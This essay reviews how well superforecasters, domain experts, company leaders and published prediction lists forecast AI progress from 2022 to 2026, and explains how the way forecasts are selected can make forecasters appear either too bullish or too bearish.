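The largest test of forecasters against later AI progress began in the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate predictions, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

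Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
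| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Better language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to treat the table as one large mistake about how fast those models would improve. The experts made the same mistake as the superforecasters, though they had given the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have given them a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

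Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so a general habit of doubting or believing in new technology isn't enough to make someone a good forecaster.

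People who gave AI or nuclear weapons a high chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 were also not clearly better or worse than others at the short-term questions that have been settled. A good score for 2025 is therefore little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2100, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic.

### "No change" and "the trend continues"

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, beat the typical individual in the tournament. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly, which suits both rules. The median of all participants' forecasts did much better than the typical individual and probably slightly better than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

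A forecast of no change would have done very badly on the benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have missed by 26 points, while the median respondent missed by 7. It would have beaten the median respondent on public worry about technology, missing by less than 0.2 points compared with almost 1.4.

A forecaster who assumed no change in programmers' jobs and a continuing trend in test scores would have avoided Eric Schmidt's mistake about programmers and many of the experts' mistakes about AI's abilities. But knowing which assumption to use takes judgment, and trends can speed up, as METR's did.

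### Experts' forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

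In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with Claude's help. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasting, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI also seems to have solved another in September, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would solve such a problem in about 2054. Todd had given only a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Schmidt predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

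The panel was also too cautious about agents' ability to do long tasks. In the spring of 2026, its members forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that agents would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

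The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, even though superforecasters had been more skeptical about AI than the experts in 2022. Medians also hide large disagreements. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

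Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests reading "in six months" from a company leader as "in six to 18 months", which is a delay ratio between 1 and 3. Many of the executives' narrower claims fit this range, including Amodei's about code at Anthropic and Zuckerberg's about coding ability. The broader claims about replacing workers don't, because they remain unfulfilled and their final ratios are unknown.

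Todd's evidence comes mainly from test scores, mathematics and revenue. Revenue shows that customers found AI worth paying for, and it surprised even very bullish people. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion. But Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or economic output, which is what he and most forecasters had expected. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI therefore applies to models' abilities and sales, but not to their effect on the economy.

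### Two lists without probabilities

*2025 in AI predictions* seems to contradict Todd, since nine of the twelve settled forecasts in this annual tally overestimated AI. Its compiler, Jessica Taylor, collected notable predictions instead of surveying a fixed group. One forecaster wrongly predicted that the agent Manus would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another wrongly predicted that, within six months, a small model would match GPT-4 and keep learning without limit.

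Several claims about 2026 in the same collection look just as weak. David Patterson saw "zero chance" that AI wouldn't be able to do all jobs by the end of 2026. Taken literally, that is a 100% forecast, and it will get the worst possible Brier score, 1, unless such an AI appears within the next 25 days. Emad Mostaque thought that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Schmidt's prediction that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year was much better.

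The annual State of AI Report has a more balanced record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades those from the previous edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, the report counted 33 as correct (48%), 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Half credit for the partly correct ones raises the score to 57%. Its predictions about companies' products and behavior were more accurate than those about investment and geopolitics.

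They say most of their failed predictions were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. This had not happened by the deadline but did happen later.

The writers predict specific and often unlikely events, so getting 48% right is not equivalent to tossing a coin. The figure also doesn't show whether they were overconfident. They were almost perfectly calibrated if they privately gave each prediction a 50% chance, but far too sure if they gave each 80%. The results also depend on how partly correct predictions are graded. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were fully correct, compared with 53% of the earlier ones. With half credit, the drop is much smaller, from 59% to 45%, because five of the ten were partly correct. The writers decide themselves what counts as partly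 correct, though they publish their reasons.

### How selection produces opposite results

Taylor's list and Todd's article can both be accurate, because they cover different forecasts. Suppose five people predict when agents will first manage a certain job, naming 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029. It happens in 2027, so they are right on average. At the end of 2026, only the first two deadlines have passed, and both predictions were too early. Anyone who scores only the forecasts whose deadlines have passed by then will conclude that forecasters overestimate AI.

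Now suppose forecasters expect two breakthroughs in 2027, and one comes in 2026 and the other in 2028. They are again right on average. But at the end of 2026, the only breakthrough so far has come sooner than they expected, so anyone who looks only at milestones already reached will conclude that forecasters underestimate AI.

Taylor's list mostly has the first bias, since people had named 2025 as the date. Todd's most striking examples have the second, such as the kind of mathematics problem that researchers didn't expect AI to solve until about 2054. The AI 2025 survey largely avoids both, because every question closed on the same date and could be answered then, whether AI had done well or badly.

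Famous predictions are also biased toward extremes, because journalists are likely to quote the few people who say something will happen next month or never. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and four of its five settled forecasts failed. It also counts Altman's hedged statement about agents joining the workforce as a miss. By contrast, many of Marcus's 2,218 claims were too obvious to be worth predicting.

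How accurate each camp looks depends as much on which subjects a collection covers as on whose forecasts it includes. The respondents in the AI 2025 survey would look well calibrated in a collection limited to test scores, too bearish in one about revenue and too bullish in one about public opinion. For agents, a collection of forecasts about coding tests will favor the bullish side, and one about replacing staff will favor the skeptics, even if the same people made all the forecasts.
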